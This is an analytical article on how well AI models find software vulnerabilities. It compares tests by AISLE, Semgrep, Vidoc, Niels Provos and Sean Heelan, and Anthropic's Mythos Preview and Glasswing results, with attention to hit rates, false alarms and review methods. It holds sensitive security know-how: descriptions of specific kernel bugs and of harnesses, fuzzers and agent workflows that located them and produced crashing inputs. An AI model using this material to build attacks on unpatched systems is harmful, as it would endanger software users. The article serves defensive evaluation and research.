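*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Fort, argues that success in AI cybersecurity depends mainly on the system around the model. AISLE's business is building such a system, which finds, checks and patches vulnerabilities using models from several companies. To support his argument, Fort gave the code behind both bugs to eight models, mostly small or cheap ones. Each model received one prompt and had no tools.

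The prompt for the FreeBSD bug contained `svc_rpc_gss_validate` and an explanation that the function handles credentials from the network and that `oa_length` comes from the incoming packet. The Hacker News commenter johnfn quoted the beginning of the prompt and wrote that only 27 lines of the function followed. The models had to assess this code for security vulnerabilities.

All eight models found the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Seven models correctly calculated that 96 bytes remained in the buffer. DeepSeek R1 answered 88, which Fort called arguably the most precise answer because it also counted the fields for the credential's type and length. But the eight fields already include those two, and Johnston's fix allows exactly 96 bytes. DeepSeek R1 still recognized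 the flaw, but Fort's assessment of its answer shows that the grading needs checking too.

The SACK test was much harder, even with a hint. Fort says that his prompts often contained hints and gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example, which describes the least obvious step of the SACK bug. He graded the answers from A+ to F. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters per token, got an A+ for the full chain of reasoning, though he describes the null pointer as implicit. Kimi K2 came second with an A-, for explaining the overflow but only part of the missing check. DeepSeek R1 identified the null pointer but dismissed the possibility of wraparound. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD bug as critical, called the SACK code "robust to such scenarios".

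Each grade reflects a single answer, so this test doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-120b would succeed nearly every time or got lucky. A model that calls every function vulnerable would also have passed the FreeBSD test, and when Fort later showed most of these models the repaired function, they usually reported a bug there too. He describes the original results as an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search a whole program themselves.

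### Semgrep's test: the whole file, then the function

Researchers at Semgrep, which sells tools that scan source code for security problems, wanted to see what models would find without AISLE's hints. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), they tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus with a simple prompt along the lines of "find the vulnerability in this file". For each of the two bugs, they ran each model eight times on the whole file and eight times on only the vulnerable function.

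The table totals the results of the individual runs, which do not always match Semgrep's summaries. "Complete" means that the run got Semgrep's highest score.

| Bug and supplied code | Main finding at least partly right | Right function mentioned, but not as the main finding | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACK, whole file | 1 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0 |
| SACK, function only | 32 of 40 | | 4 |
| FreeBSD, whole file | 2 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 0 |
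| FreeBSD, function only | 35 of 40 | | 0 |

Models did much better when they were given only the relevant function instead of the whole file. Opus 4.6 missed the SACK bug in all eight whole-file runs, but it found at least two of the bug's three parts every time it was given only the function. Gemini was the exception and found nothing in the SACK function in any of its eight runs.

The SACK scores also show what remained difficult after someone had located the function. Semgrep recorded separately whether each run found the missing check, the wraparound and the null pointer. With the function alone, 32 runs found the missing check and 29 the null pointer, but only four found the wraparound that connects them. Without that connection, the null pointer looks unreachable, and a careful reviewer might reject the report. DeepSeek R1 produced two of the four complete answers, but one of the two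 concluded that the code was safe. That answer still got the highest score because it contained all the right keywords, so some of the other scores may be too high.

Semgrep's headline claim is that no model found either bug without "extremely revealing hints". That is too strong for SACK, because three function-only runs, whose only help was the choice of function, found all three parts of the bug without reaching that mistaken conclusion.

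The zeros for FreeBSD are less meaningful than they look. The highest score required the model to mention the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow, but `xdr_callmsg`, which is in another file, enforces that limit. A model that saw only the supplied code could have known the limit only from memory. The next-highest score required a "RNDUP bypass" (`RNDUP` rounds a length up), which neither Johnston nor Anthropic's bug report mentions as part of the bug. The 35 runs that identified the problem at least broadly are a better measure of how easy it was to recognize.

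For whole files, Semgrep's scoring is also strict about the order of findings. Opus 4.6 pointed to the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but only after reporting something else. A person who read those seven reports to the end would have found the bug, along with at least one false lead in each.

Semgrep's whole-file test differed from Anthropic's method, which Semgrep says it followed. Anthropic's agents could run the program and test their ideas, and they had about a thousand attempts at OpenBSD, while Semgrep gave each model eight. Semgrep also didn't include Mythos Preview, so the test can't show that it would have done better than the other models under the same conditions. In Semgrep's *Mythos* (2026), the company's founder called Mythos a significant advance. A later comparison, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, covered a different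 type of bug, in which a program fails to check whether a user may access a particular record. Mythos came 15th of 17 in the share of known bugs it found. However, Semgrep judged Mythos's answers by a different method from the others', and one of the systems was Semgrep's own.

### Is isolating the function part of the problem or part of the solution?

Fort's case for cheap models starts from the fact that every practical search divides up the program somehow. Anthropic's harness gave each agent a file to focus on, and a simple program with no understanding of security can divide a file further into functions. If a model is cheap enough to examine every function, nobody has to know in advance which one matters. When the model reaches the vulnerable function, it will be in much the same position as the models in AISLE's test. On this view, finding the right function depends on coverage, and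 an expensive model that chooses where to look may even do worse than a cheap one that looks everywhere.

The opposing argument is that checking every function with a model doesn't show which one is vulnerable. AISLE tested models only on functions with a real bug, and someone who knew the bug wrote the context and the hint. In a kernel with 100,000 functions, a model that wrongly flags 1% of safe functions would report the SACK bug along with about a thousand false positives. johnfn compared the test to finding the needle, removing most of the hay and then asking whether there is a needle. Semgrep similarly argues that finding a known bug means little unless the number of false positives is also known.

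Both arguments are sound within their limits. They differ on the testable question of whether a harness that isn't given the answer can select the code and give the model a useful prompt without producing so many false alarms that the real flaw is hard to find.

### Vidoc: letting the model divide the file

Vidoc Security, which sells a tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, came closest to testing the effect of isolation alone in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. The company's researchers chose the file, but the model under test divided it into chunks. A separate agent then examined each chunk and could open any other file in the repository to check suspected flaws. For FreeBSD, `svc_rpc_gss_validate` was chunk 30 of 42.

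Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the FreeBSD bug in three out of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the SACK bug in all three, while GPT-5.4 never did. The Opus 4.6 result strongly supports Fort's side, because the same model had failed all eight times in Semgrep's test, when it was given the whole OpenBSD file. Dividing up the file, which the model did itself, seems to be why it succeeded this time.

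Chunking may not explain the whole improvement, because the agents could also look up how OpenBSD compares byte numbers, which the isolated function in Semgrep's test doesn't show. Vidoc Security counted a run as a success if it reached the same root cause or an equivalent one, which may be easier than finding all three of Semgrep's parts. The company also doesn't say what the agents reported about the other 41 FreeBSD chunks. If they had reported nonexistent bugs in half of those chunks, the three successes would be much less useful to someone who didn't already know where to look.

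### AISLE's scanner: every file in the kernel

AISLE replied to the criticism of its first test by building nano-analyzer, a scanner that examines every file in a program without anyone choosing the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes three stages. First, a cheap model writes a short security briefing about a file, covering details such as where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In a second call, the model uses the briefing to look for vulnerabilities. Finally, it reviews each finding several times and can search the whole program for relevant text. By default, all three stages use GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time.

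Fort first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD bug. Six models had three runs each, and 13 of the 18 runs found the bug. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's whole-file test. That is good evidence that the harness matters. The scanner's prompts focus on memory errors in C, including missing length checks, and AISLE wrote them after the bug was public. But every file gets the same prompts, so they don't reveal where the bug is.

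He then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. AISLE looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and reported several real bugs. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer confirmed one of them, in the same authentication code as CVE-2026-4747. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, which had been in the networking code for about 26 years. Together, this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the tests cost under $100.

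These bugs are new, so nobody could have given the scanner a hint about where to find them. This answers much of the objection that AISLE's models could recognize a flaw only after someone else had found it. But it doesn't show that the scanner would have led anyone to CVE-2026-4747. Fort argues that it would have, because the scanner treats each file separately and so should get the same result in a full scan. He doesn't say how high the finding would have ranked, though, and if it had ranked 200th, nobody at AISLE would have looked at it closely.

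Fort also compares the price of GPT-5.4-nano with "tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's work, but Carlini and colleagues give no cost for the FreeBSD search. Their figures are for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and cover hundreds of runs that also found other bugs.

The scanner's record on subtler bugs is weaker. AISLE reported several suspected bugs in OpenBSD, but Fort doesn't claim that the scanner found the SACK bug again. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found with its main system, and some of the others weren't found by any model. Fort expects it to miss many of the more complex vulnerabilities that AISLE has found. He mentions that GPT-5.4-nano noticed something suspicious in a chain of four functions, which would be directly relevant to cross-function reasoning, but he doesn't identify the bug or explain what the model worked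 out.

### The man who committed the bug

Another replication comes from Niels Provos, the computer security researcher who committed OpenBSD's SACK code, including the bug, in 1998. He described it on the blog of APNIC, the Internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. He used IronCurtain, his own open-source harness, in which one agent keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialized agent works next. He doesn't sell IronCurtain, but he hoped to attract users and contributors.

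An agent using Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus 4.6, found the bug by reading the old code and tracing how data flowed through it. It couldn't prove the bug was real because its container couldn't run OpenBSD. Provos then switched to Opus 4.6 and steered it by hand. The model wrote a fuzzer for the single function. The fuzzer swept through the possible inputs in seconds and narrowed the trigger down to a difference of two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion. The model then wrote a test that crashed a real OpenBSD system in a virtual machine.

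A model that suspects the function can use the fuzzer to find the wraparound instead of working it out by reasoning alone, because a computer can try billions of numbers very quickly when it runs only a small piece of code. Semgrep's scores show how useful that could be, since many runs found the missing check and the null pointer but not the connection between them. However, the fuzzer only works after someone or something has chosen the function.

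Provos knew about the bug and directed his workflow at the code that contained it. He doesn't say how much of OpenBSD the agents had to search, or how many other reports they produced. He concludes that the harness, rather than access to a restricted model, makes such discoveries possible, but he adds that the model still needs a minimum level of capability. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow. A typical investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet or $150 with Opus, which is affordable for most companies but far more than AISLE's scanner costs per file.

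Fort's argument holds up well for the FreeBSD bug. Cheap models with a simple harness found it when given the whole file, and the same harness found new bugs nearby. The argument is weaker for the SACK bug, because although Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could find it with a good harness, both were capable commercial models, and in each case a person had chosen the target. None of these tests repeated the search of an entire kernel that originally led to the bug.

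### Hard to find, but not because of the number of functions

Developers and security researchers overlooked the FreeBSD bug for 17 years and the SACK bug for 27, but neither requires a long chain of functions. The FreeBSD bug was easy to understand, and the hard part was choosing that function among the thousands in the kernel. The SACK bug also required some unusual arithmetic. A bug's age is therefore a poor guide to how much code someone has to connect. Mythos Preview may well be able to trace a problem through many functions, but these two discoveries are weak evidence that it can.

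The tests that isolated a function worked only because the whole bug was inside it. The same approach would probably miss the ksmbd logoff bug, which o3 reported when its prompt contained all the request handlers. A harness that examines small pieces of code needs to give the model access to other functions. Vidoc's harness does this by letting its agents open other files.

Vidoc's results on FFmpeg suggest that looking in the right place isn't always enough. The FFmpeg bug comes from a combination of steps that each look safe. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each made three attempts to find it, using the same harness that had worked every time for FreeBSD. Both found suspicious code in the right general area, but neither identified the cause.

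## How often repeated runs missed the bugs

Three failed attempts per model, as in Vidoc Security's FFmpeg test, can't show whether a model can't find the bug or just seldom finds it. Telling the two apart takes many runs on the same material. Among the publicized bugs, the ksmbd Kerberos bug comes closest to having enough runs, because Heelan made 100 for each combination of model and prompt.

### From 8 hits in 100 runs to 1

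| Model and supplied code | Runs that found the bug | Misses | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, session setup (about 3,300 lines) | 8 of 100 | 92 | 4% to 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, session setup | 3 of 100 | 97 | 1% to 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, session setup | 0 of 100 | 100 | 0% to 4% |
| o3, all handlers (about 12,000 lines) | 1 of 100 | 99 | 0.2% to 5% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals by Wilson's method, which works well for counts near zero. The intervals are wide because even 100 runs produce only a few hits.

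o3 did not miss the bug in the same way each time. With the smaller prompt, it concluded in 66 runs that there was no bug, and Heelan classes "the remaining 28 reports" as false positives. Together with the eight correct ones, that makes 102 outcomes from 100 runs, which he doesn't explain. He may have counted runs in one case and reports in the other, since a single run can contain two reports.

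The data only weakly support his description of o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test. If both models had the same true hit rate, a gap at least as large as 8 hits against 3 would appear about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.21). The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is much harder to explain by chance (p = 0.007).

o3 found the Kerberos bug 8 times with the smaller prompt and once with the larger one (p = 0.035). The larger prompt probably made the bug harder to find, but one more hit with that prompt would have raised p to 0.10. The drop may have occurred because o3 lost track of the relevant lines among so many others, or because it found something else to report. A run that correctly described only the logoff bug would count as a miss here.

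Smaller tests are even less conclusive. In Vidoc Security's test on the OpenBSD bug, Opus 4.6 found the bug in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none of its three, a difference that also gives p = 0.10.

### The logoff bug has no published rate

Heelan found "a report" of the logoff bug in the output from the larger prompt, so at least one of the 100 runs described it, but he doesn't say how many did. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, without saying exactly what he counted.

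Even an exact count would probably overstate o3's detection rate slightly, because people hear about a new bug only if some run reports it. Suppose a program contains 20 unknown bugs and each run has a 1% chance of reporting any given one. After 100 runs, about 13 will have been reported at least once. Those 13 will average about 1.6 reports each, although the expected number for every bug is 1. Avoiding this bias would require counting reports in a fresh set of runs.

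### How many runs it takes

Call the chance that one run finds the bug p. The chance that it misses is 1 - p, and if the runs are independent, the chance that all of N runs miss is (1 - p)^N. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^N

With o3's 8% and ten runs, this comes to 57%. To find the number of runs that gives a 95% chance, set the formula equal to 0.95 and solve for N:

N = log(0.05) / log(1 - p)

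If o3 finds the bug in 8% of runs, 36 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At 1%, it takes 299 runs. The 8% rate came from a prompt of about 27,000 tokens and the 1% rate from one of about 100,000, so o3 has to read about 1 million tokens in the first case and 30 million in the second, in addition to the text it writes.

These numbers are rough estimates because the true rates are unknown. If each true rate lies within its interval, the number of runs needed is between 19 and 72 for the smaller prompt and between 54 and about 1,700 for the larger one.

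### Why the larger prompt may still be worth it

The comparison so far covers only the Kerberos bug. The smaller, session-setup prompt left out the logoff handler, so no number of runs with it would have revealed the logoff bug. Once one run with that prompt has found the Kerberos bug, more runs mostly find it again. The 100 runs with the larger prompt used about 10 million input tokens and found both bugs.

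The smaller prompt is likely the better choice for getting a steady flow of correct reports. It produced about three hits per million input tokens. If the larger prompt found each bug in 1% of runs, it would have to contain about 30 different bugs to match that. But repeated reports of an old bug don't help someone looking for new ones. For them, the larger prompt becomes useful once the smaller ones stop producing anything new, or when they suspect a bug that spans several handlers.

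Heelan could also have used the same number of tokens for nearly four of the smaller prompts, each covering a different handler. That would probably have worked better for finding bugs confined to one handler, but worse for finding the logoff bug.

### An average can hide bugs that no run will find

In the comments below his post, Heelan compares using a model to fuzzing, "where you are sampling from a distribution". The comparison works well for repeated runs of one model with one prompt on one bug, because the runs share no memory and each is a new draw with the same chance of success. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated attempts by models, proves that the chance of at least one success then rises towards 100% with more attempts, as long as the chance per attempt isn't zero.

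The formula goes wrong when someone measures an average rate over many bugs and then treats it as the rate for each. Suppose that one run finds 8% of the bugs in a collection. The table shows three ways in which that could come about:

| Chance of finding each bug in one run | Found after 1 run | After 36 runs | After 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for every bug | 8% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Close to zero for most bugs and high for a few | 8% | 29% | 40% |
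| 100% for 8% of the bugs, zero for the rest | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The three cases look the same after one run. The middle row uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.08 and 0.92. *When More Sampling Hurts* uses this family of curves to model differences in difficulty. In this row, each additional run finds fewer new bugs than the one before, because runs tend to find the easy bugs first. In the last row, additional runs find no new bugs.

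Researchers call misses correlated if a run is more likely to miss a bug when another run has missed it. This happens because the runs share a cause of failure, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or code missing from the prompt, not because they influence one another.

### A Bluetooth bug that nine runs called safe

*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure on CVE-2021-3640, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's Bluetooth code. The function `sco_sock_sendmsg` locks a socket (the kernel's record of one end of a connection), calls `sco_send_frame` to send a message, then unlocks the socket with `release_sock`. The socket can become invalid while `sco_send_frame` is copying the user's message, so `release_sock` may use an object that no longer exists. The fix copies the message into a separate buffer before taking the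 lock.

The researchers gave the function to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first running the model on its own and then inside two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which could search the whole repository. They ran each set-up three times, and the model judged the code safe in all nine runs. It gave essentially the same reason each time: `release_sock` only unlocks the socket and doesn't free any memory, so the pointer must still be valid. The description of `release_sock` is reasonable but irrelevant to the bug, because the object becomes invalid during the call before `release_sock`.

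Nine misses in a row are weak evidence by themselves, because they would happen 47% of the time even if each run had an independent 8% chance of finding the bug. The runs' shared reason for failing is better evidence, since unlucky runs would more likely have failed in different ways.

The nine runs were also far from independent, because they all used the same model at temperature zero, where it always picks its most likely next token and repeated runs tend to be similar. The experiment therefore can't show that other models would make this mistake, or that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would make it every time at a higher temperature. It does show that access to the repository wasn't enough to prevent the mistake. An agent that is already sure a pointer is valid has little reason to look up what the previous call does.

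In another exchange, the prompt listed the call to `sco_send_frame` as a possible invalidation and included an instruction not to dismiss invalidations that happen across calls. The model still dismissed the call, for the same reason as before.

More runs can't correct an error like this, because every run starts from the same false assumption. A majority vote would make matters worse, since nine identical verdicts look like strong agreement. The way to improve the odds of finding the bug is to change something the runs share.

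Zhao and colleagues built a system, LeanGuard, so that the model doesn't make the final decision about a possible bug. LeanGuard lists the places where the code may use an object after invalidating it, and a proof checker keeps each warning open unless the code contains a step that makes the use safe. The model can propose removing a warning, but LeanGuard keeps it if it matches a known dangerous pattern. The system flagged the Bluetooth bug. Across use-after-free bugs in general, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22% on its own and 39% with LeanGuard, averaged over three runs. Most still went undetected, and the researchers had to write separate rules for each type of bug.

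Another approach is to supply the missing knowledge. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) derived 1,033 rules from fixes to known vulnerabilities. Each of their agents decides whether a particular place in the code breaks a particular rule, instead of searching freely. This could help where a model has never learned that some pattern is dangerous, but the system looks for mistakes that are visible at or near a single function call. It would be poorly suited to the logoff bug, which involves two threads and a wait for the wrong connections.

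### Do repeated runs miss the same bugs?

The Bluetooth case is one example, chosen because the models failed on it. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) is a broader test, though of missing access checks instead of memory errors. Semgrep had each of five models make five scans of a repository with 27 known flaws of this kind.

If every flaw had the same chance of turning up in each scan, five scans would find far more than one. The third column shows how much more, calculated with the formula above:

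| Model | Average share found per scan | Expected after five independent scans | Actually found in five scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 | 16% | 58% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 14% | 53% | 22% |
| MiniMax M3 | 16% | 58% | 19% |
| Opus 4.8 | 14% | 53% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 56% | 15% |

Every model fell far short of the expected figure. GPT-5.5 found nothing new in its four extra scans, while Kimi K2.7 found more with repeated scans. Combining all five models hardly helped, as together they found eight of the 27 flaws, one more than Kimi K2.7 alone, and missed the other 19.

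Semgrep read the code at the 19 missed places and attributed about half of the misses to depth, meaning that the missing check depended on code spread along the path of a request. Reasoning across functions matters most for this kind of bug. In the other half, the flaw was as simple as ones the models had found but involved a less familiar kind of record. The models reliably noticed a missing check on file downloads, a textbook example, but overlooked the same mistake in code that handled documents or prompts.

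Semgrep deliberately chose its most difficult repository, so these figures are probably worse than usual. Semgrep's own scanner found only two of the 19.

A larger study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), gives more reason to mix models. It covers 24 configurations, each run twice. Together they found 265 security flaws that an external check confirmed, while the best single configuration found 160. A single run typically found 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two runs.

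The two results are compatible. Semgrep started from a list of known flaws, so it could count those that every model missed. The 265 flaws include only those that at least one run found. Models can find different bugs and still all miss many others. The figures of 68% to 91% are therefore not hit rates in Heelan's sense, and subtracting them from 100% doesn't give a miss rate.

Consistency between runs also depends on the type of finding. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same JavaScript code five times. Of the 158 findings that matched a report from Snyk's own static analyser, 134 appeared in all five scans. Of the models' 161 other findings, only 22 appeared in all five, and 80 appeared just once. The models in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) were less consistent. None gave the same results in all three identical attempts to find known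 vulnerabilities in web plugins, and for some models, detection was close to a coin flip.

Keeping only the reports that recur across runs, to filter out noise, can discard real bugs like the ones in ksmbd. If o3 has an 8% chance of finding the Kerberos bug in one run, it has about a 5% chance of finding it at least twice in five runs. With the larger prompt, o3 found the bug only once in 100 runs, so even requiring two reports out of 100 would have removed it.

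### Anthropic's thousand runs were not repeats

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000. These runs turned up the SACK bug and several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost roughly $10,000, turned up the H.264 bug and a number of others.

Dividing one SACK bug by a thousand runs gives 0.1%, but this isn't the rate at which Mythos Preview finds the bug, because the researchers told each agent to focus on a different file. They did this partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Each agent had all of the source code, so every run that didn't report the SACK bug technically missed it. But most of those agents were told to look elsewhere, so counting their misses would mainly measure how Anthropic divided up the work.

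To calculate a useful miss rate, we would need to know how many agents started from the file containing `tcp_sack_option` and how many of those reported the bug. Carlini and colleagues give neither number. If only one agent started from that file, Mythos Preview succeeded in one out of one, which is compatible with almost any true rate. The same problem applies to FFmpeg, and for the FreeBSD bug they don't even give the total number of runs.

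The run that found the SACK bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of the whole search, in which runs averaged at most $20 each, is therefore a better measure of what the discovery cost, although the search also produced other findings.

Giving each agent a different file makes sense if runs on the same file tend to agree, because a second run would then add little. If they don't agree, a search with one run per file can miss many bugs. For example, if an agent with the right file finds a bug like this one only 10% of the time, the search would miss nine out of ten such bugs, and its results would not show that it had missed them.

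### No rerun on newer models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of Heelan's test on a 2026 model. Heelan wrote in the comments that he was planning new experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models. The closest test is noperator's from 2025, in which GPT-5 found the Kerberos bug in all ten runs after other software had selected the code.

An exact rerun may no longer be possible because Heelan deleted the original file of ksmbd code and had to recreate it for publication. He believes the new version is effectively identical, but he didn't repeat the runs to check.

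A bigger obstacle is that the bug, its fix and his explanation of both have been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on them. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on undiscovered bugs. If a 2026 model found the Kerberos bug in 90 of 100 runs, the cause could be better reasoning than o3's or memorized training data. A low score would be easier to interpret, because a model that missed the bug after training on a description of it would probably have missed it without that training too.

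## How the reports were checked, and what a correct report proves

A model's bug report can be wrong, so someone has to check it. Some reports can be checked in seconds by running the program. For others, a person has to read the code and judge the model's argument, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

### Confirmation by crash

The easiest bugs to confirm are memory errors that happen every time a program receives a certain input. The model supplies the input, and the checker runs it on a copy of the program built with AddressSanitizer. If AddressSanitizer stops the program, there is a bug, whether or not the model's explanation makes sense. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and had seen no false positives in FFmpeg when they made their announcement.

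A crash doesn't confirm the rest of the report. Big Sleep's first crash in SQLite was real, but the agent had been looking for a slightly different bug. The crash was also only a failed assertion, which doesn't prove that the program does anything harmful. The evidence of harm is a separate AddressSanitizer result in the bug report, which the security site Vulners republishes.

AddressSanitizer's output can be incomplete too, because it normally describes only the first invalid access. Carlini and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel. The automatic tester Syzkaller triggered an invalid read and classified the bug as a read, but the code then used the same wrong position to write to memory, which is usually more dangerous.

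A working attack is better evidence of how serious a bug is than the source code alone. Carlini and colleagues say that from reading only the code, they might have thought a standard protection would make the FreeBSD overflow harmless. Mythos Preview's attack showed that the protection didn't cover this buffer. Even so, people may not fully understand an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues say they are very confident that two other attacks by the model work, but less confident in their own understanding of them.

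Models can also use crashes during the search. Anthropic says that Claude works best with a "task verifier", a tool that reliably checks an agent's results. An agent with a verifier can try one idea after another until something crashes, so the crash is weak evidence that the agent worked out the input rather than finding it by trial and error.

Some real bugs never trigger AddressSanitizer. In the second SQLite bug, a position that is cut down to 0 makes SQLite read the wrong column's entry, which is still a valid memory access. Logic bugs, such as a login function that lets in the wrong person, don't trigger it either. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their nearly perfect check for logic bugs.

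### Confirmation by argument

Race conditions are harder to confirm because the error occurs only with certain timing. The Linux kernel has its own version of AddressSanitizer, which could catch the invalid read in the ksmbd logoff bug and so prove that the bug exists. But a test might run thousands of times without the two threads executing in the order that triggers the bug, so the absence of a crash is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

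Developers can add a pause to a test copy of the code to make the dangerous order more likely. But they need a theory of which steps must overlap to know where to put the pause, so somebody has to assess the argument first.

Heelan confirmed o3's logoff report by reading it, and his post doesn't describe a test that triggered the bug. A reader can check the report's two main claims, about the missing reference and the wait for only one connection, against the source code. If either is wrong, the argument fails.

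Heelan was unusually well prepared to judge the report because he already knew ksmbd and session binding. A reader without that background might have rejected the correct report or accepted several false ones.

He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50 "in this case", presumably meaning with the larger prompt, since o3 produced 28 false reports and 8 correct ones with the smaller one. If the ratio means 50 false reports for each correct one, and each takes ten minutes to judge, a reader spends more than eight hours on false reports for every real bug. But the ratio could also come from two correct reports in 100 runs, one for each bug. The "noise" would then include runs that reported nothing, which take hardly any time to read.

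The ratio matters much less for bugs that a program can check. A computer could discard 50 inputs that don't crash SQLite while the researcher does something else. With a race condition, the researcher has to do most of the filtering.

### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Anthropic has published several figures on how its models' reports fared when people checked them. They answer different questions.

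Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, and Carlini and colleagues say that every one was a true positive. The reports came with inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had asked Anthropic to send all of them in bulk, even if it wasn't clear that a crash was related to security. Twenty-two of the reports described vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high-severity. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) also reports that Mozilla said it had fixed more than 100 bugs, including 22 security flaws.

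The perfect score therefore means that all 112 reports described real bugs, about a fifth of which were vulnerabilities. It also reflects the filter, because an idea that never led to a crash didn't become a report. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many such ideas the model had while it scanned nearly 6,000 files. The filter still helped Mozilla, which said in SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic's Claude AI* that the small test cases had let its security team verify each issue quickly.

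For Mythos Preview, Anthropic hired security experts to review reports by hand. In 198 reviewed reports, the experts' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this agreement held for the remaining findings, they had over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized them for extrapolating from so few reviews. The sample's selection is a bigger problem than its size, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

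A larger review found less agreement on severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of them (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. They therefore agreed exactly with the model's rating on at most 69% of the real findings. The 198 reports may have included less severe findings on which agreement was easier, but the 89% agreement rate clearly doesn't apply to every batch.

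Software maintainers were stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same published findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, also doubts Anthropic's share of true positives, because Anthropic had listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. This is weaker evidence because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding can also count as withdrawn if someone else had already reported the bug or if an edit gave it a new entry.

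Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% as real. The firms try to reproduce each issue, so their review is a better check than the model's own assessment. The confirmed findings include bugs that were already known and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates that Anthropic's models had produced.

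The share of findings that are real can be much lower for a single project. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a data-transfer program that Stenberg maintains. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, classed another as an ordinary bug and rejected three as false positives. If 94.2% of findings in every project were real, the chance of three or more false ones among five would be only about 0.2%. People cite curl partly because the result was striking, but the result may also reflect how thoroughly people had already searched the program. When few real bugs remain, false reports make up a larger share of the total.

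These percentages don't measure what share of vulnerabilities a model missed. Suppose a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities and a model reports 198 of them. If reviewers accept every report and severity rating, agreement is 100%, even though the model missed 802 vulnerabilities. Reviewing the reports can't reveal those 802, because no report describes them.

### The same function with and without the bug

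All eight models in AISLE's test found the FreeBSD overflow, but the test didn't show whether they would also report a vulnerability in safe code. Soon after AISLE published the results, a reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability.

Fort then gave both versions to a group of models, three times each. The only difference was the added check that rejects credentials too long for the buffer. Six models completed all the runs:

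| Model | Vulnerable version: reported a bug | Fixed version: called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

All six models flagged the vulnerable function every time, but only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the fixed version every time. The models raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on safe code.

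The last three models answered "vulnerable" regardless of the version. A program that always prints "vulnerable" would get the same scores without reading any code, so these models' correct answers provide no evidence that the missing check influenced their verdicts.

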